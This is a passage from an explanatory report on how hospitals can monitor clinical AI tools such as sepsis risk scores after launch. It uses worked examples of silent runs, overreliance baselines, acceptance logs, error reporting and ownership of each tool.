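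An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A hospital silently scores 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have sepsis. The tool rates 1,000 patients as high risk, 70 of whom have sepsis. The other 130 patients with sepsis are among the 9,000 with low scores.

The tool missed 65% of the sepsis cases, close to the two thirds that the Epic model missed in its independent test, yet a manager could truthfully report that 98.6% of its low scores were right. A patient's chance of having sepsis was 2% before anyone looked at the score and 1.4% after a low score, so "low risk" provided very little reassurance. A doctor on the ward could hardly discover this from experience, because about 68 low scores would be right for each wrong one. The hospital could measure this in a few months and print the result beside the score.

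The silent period can also provide a baseline for measuring overreliance. Clinicians make their decisions without seeing the tool's recommendations, so the hospital can count how often they happen to agree with the wrong ones. Suppose they agree with 30% of the wrong recommendations during the silent period and 50% after launch. If the patients and staff are otherwise similar, seeing the recommendations probably accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Without the baseline, the hospital might attribute the whole 50% to the tool. The Spanish experiment used hidden suggestions to avoid this mistake.

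Accuracy is also easier to judge before launch. Once staff respond to alerts, a correct warning may lead to early treatment that prevents serious illness, and the alert then looks like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that raised the threshold to eliminate these apparent false alarms would lose some of its most useful warnings.

### Tracking how often clinicians accept recommendations

After launch, software can record whether clinicians accept or override each recommendation, but 84% of respondents in the Black Book Research survey said their organisations did not capture overrides consistently. Even a complete record needs careful interpretation. For example, two imaginary departments might each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong.

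| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 870 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

The two departments look identical on a dashboard, but clinicians in department B accept three times as many errors and reject more good advice. To see the difference, the hospital has to find out which recommendations were right. It could ask clinicians from elsewhere to judge a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the tool's output. In a sample of 400 from each department, these reviewers would expect to find about 13 errors in A and 40 in B. The hospital needs this independent check for only some of the cases.

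A change in the acceptance rate can still be a good reason to investigate. If it rises from 80% to 95% in a year, staff may have become complacent, or the developer may have improved the model. The log should therefore record which version of the software produced each recommendation. A sudden fall could mean that the tool has started making mistakes, or that staff have lost trust in it after one memorable error. In some of the 140 studies in the 2026 review, trust fell sharply after clinicians saw the AI fail, even though it was still performing within expected limits.

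Acceptance logs are least useful for detecting omission errors. A junior doctor who sees a low sepsis score reads it and moves on without clicking "accept", so the log contains no decision. A hospital can instead start with the patients it treated for sepsis and check their scores from the hours before treatment. That would identify the night case, but only if somebody eventually diagnosed the sepsis.

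### Reporting errors and acting on the reports

Staff reports can provide explanations that are missing from a log, such as that the nurse had noted confusion but the doctor had not opened the note. However, people report only what they notice and have time to write down. If a tool makes 40 errors a month, staff might notice ten and report four. Making reporting easier could raise the number of reports to eight while the tool still makes 40 errors. If managers treat such a rise as bad news, staff will soon report fewer errors.

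Someone also has to act on what clinicians report. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control*, an article for health managers, recommends a named owner for each AI tool and a visible way for clinicians to raise concerns with that person. It also recommends that hospitals log overrides and look for patterns in them. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that departments make an inventory of their AI tools, put one person in charge of monitoring them after launch, report regularly to the clinical director and check that suppliers are meeting their own duties.

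With such a system in place, the day doctor's discovery in the night case could protect other patients:

1. The doctor flags the score in the electronic record and adds a few words, such as "low score, new confusion, fast breathing, treated for sepsis".
2. The tool's owner replies, so that the doctor knows somebody has read the report.
3. The owner searches the records for other patients who had a low score shortly before treatment for sepsis.
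4. If there are many, the owner warns the wards, tells the developer and decides with the clinical director whether to change the display or switch the score off.
5. When the developer supplies a new version, the hospital runs it silently before anyone relies on it.

The search in step 3 requires access to records and someone who can analyse them, and a small hospital may have neither. It could share the work with other hospitals that use the same product, which would also reveal rare errors sooner. The silent run in step 5 matters because an updated model that catches more cases of sepsis overall may miss some that the old one caught, and staff who have learned the old version's weaknesses will be looking for the wrong mistakes. The run is easy to skip because vendors usually promise that an update is an improvement.
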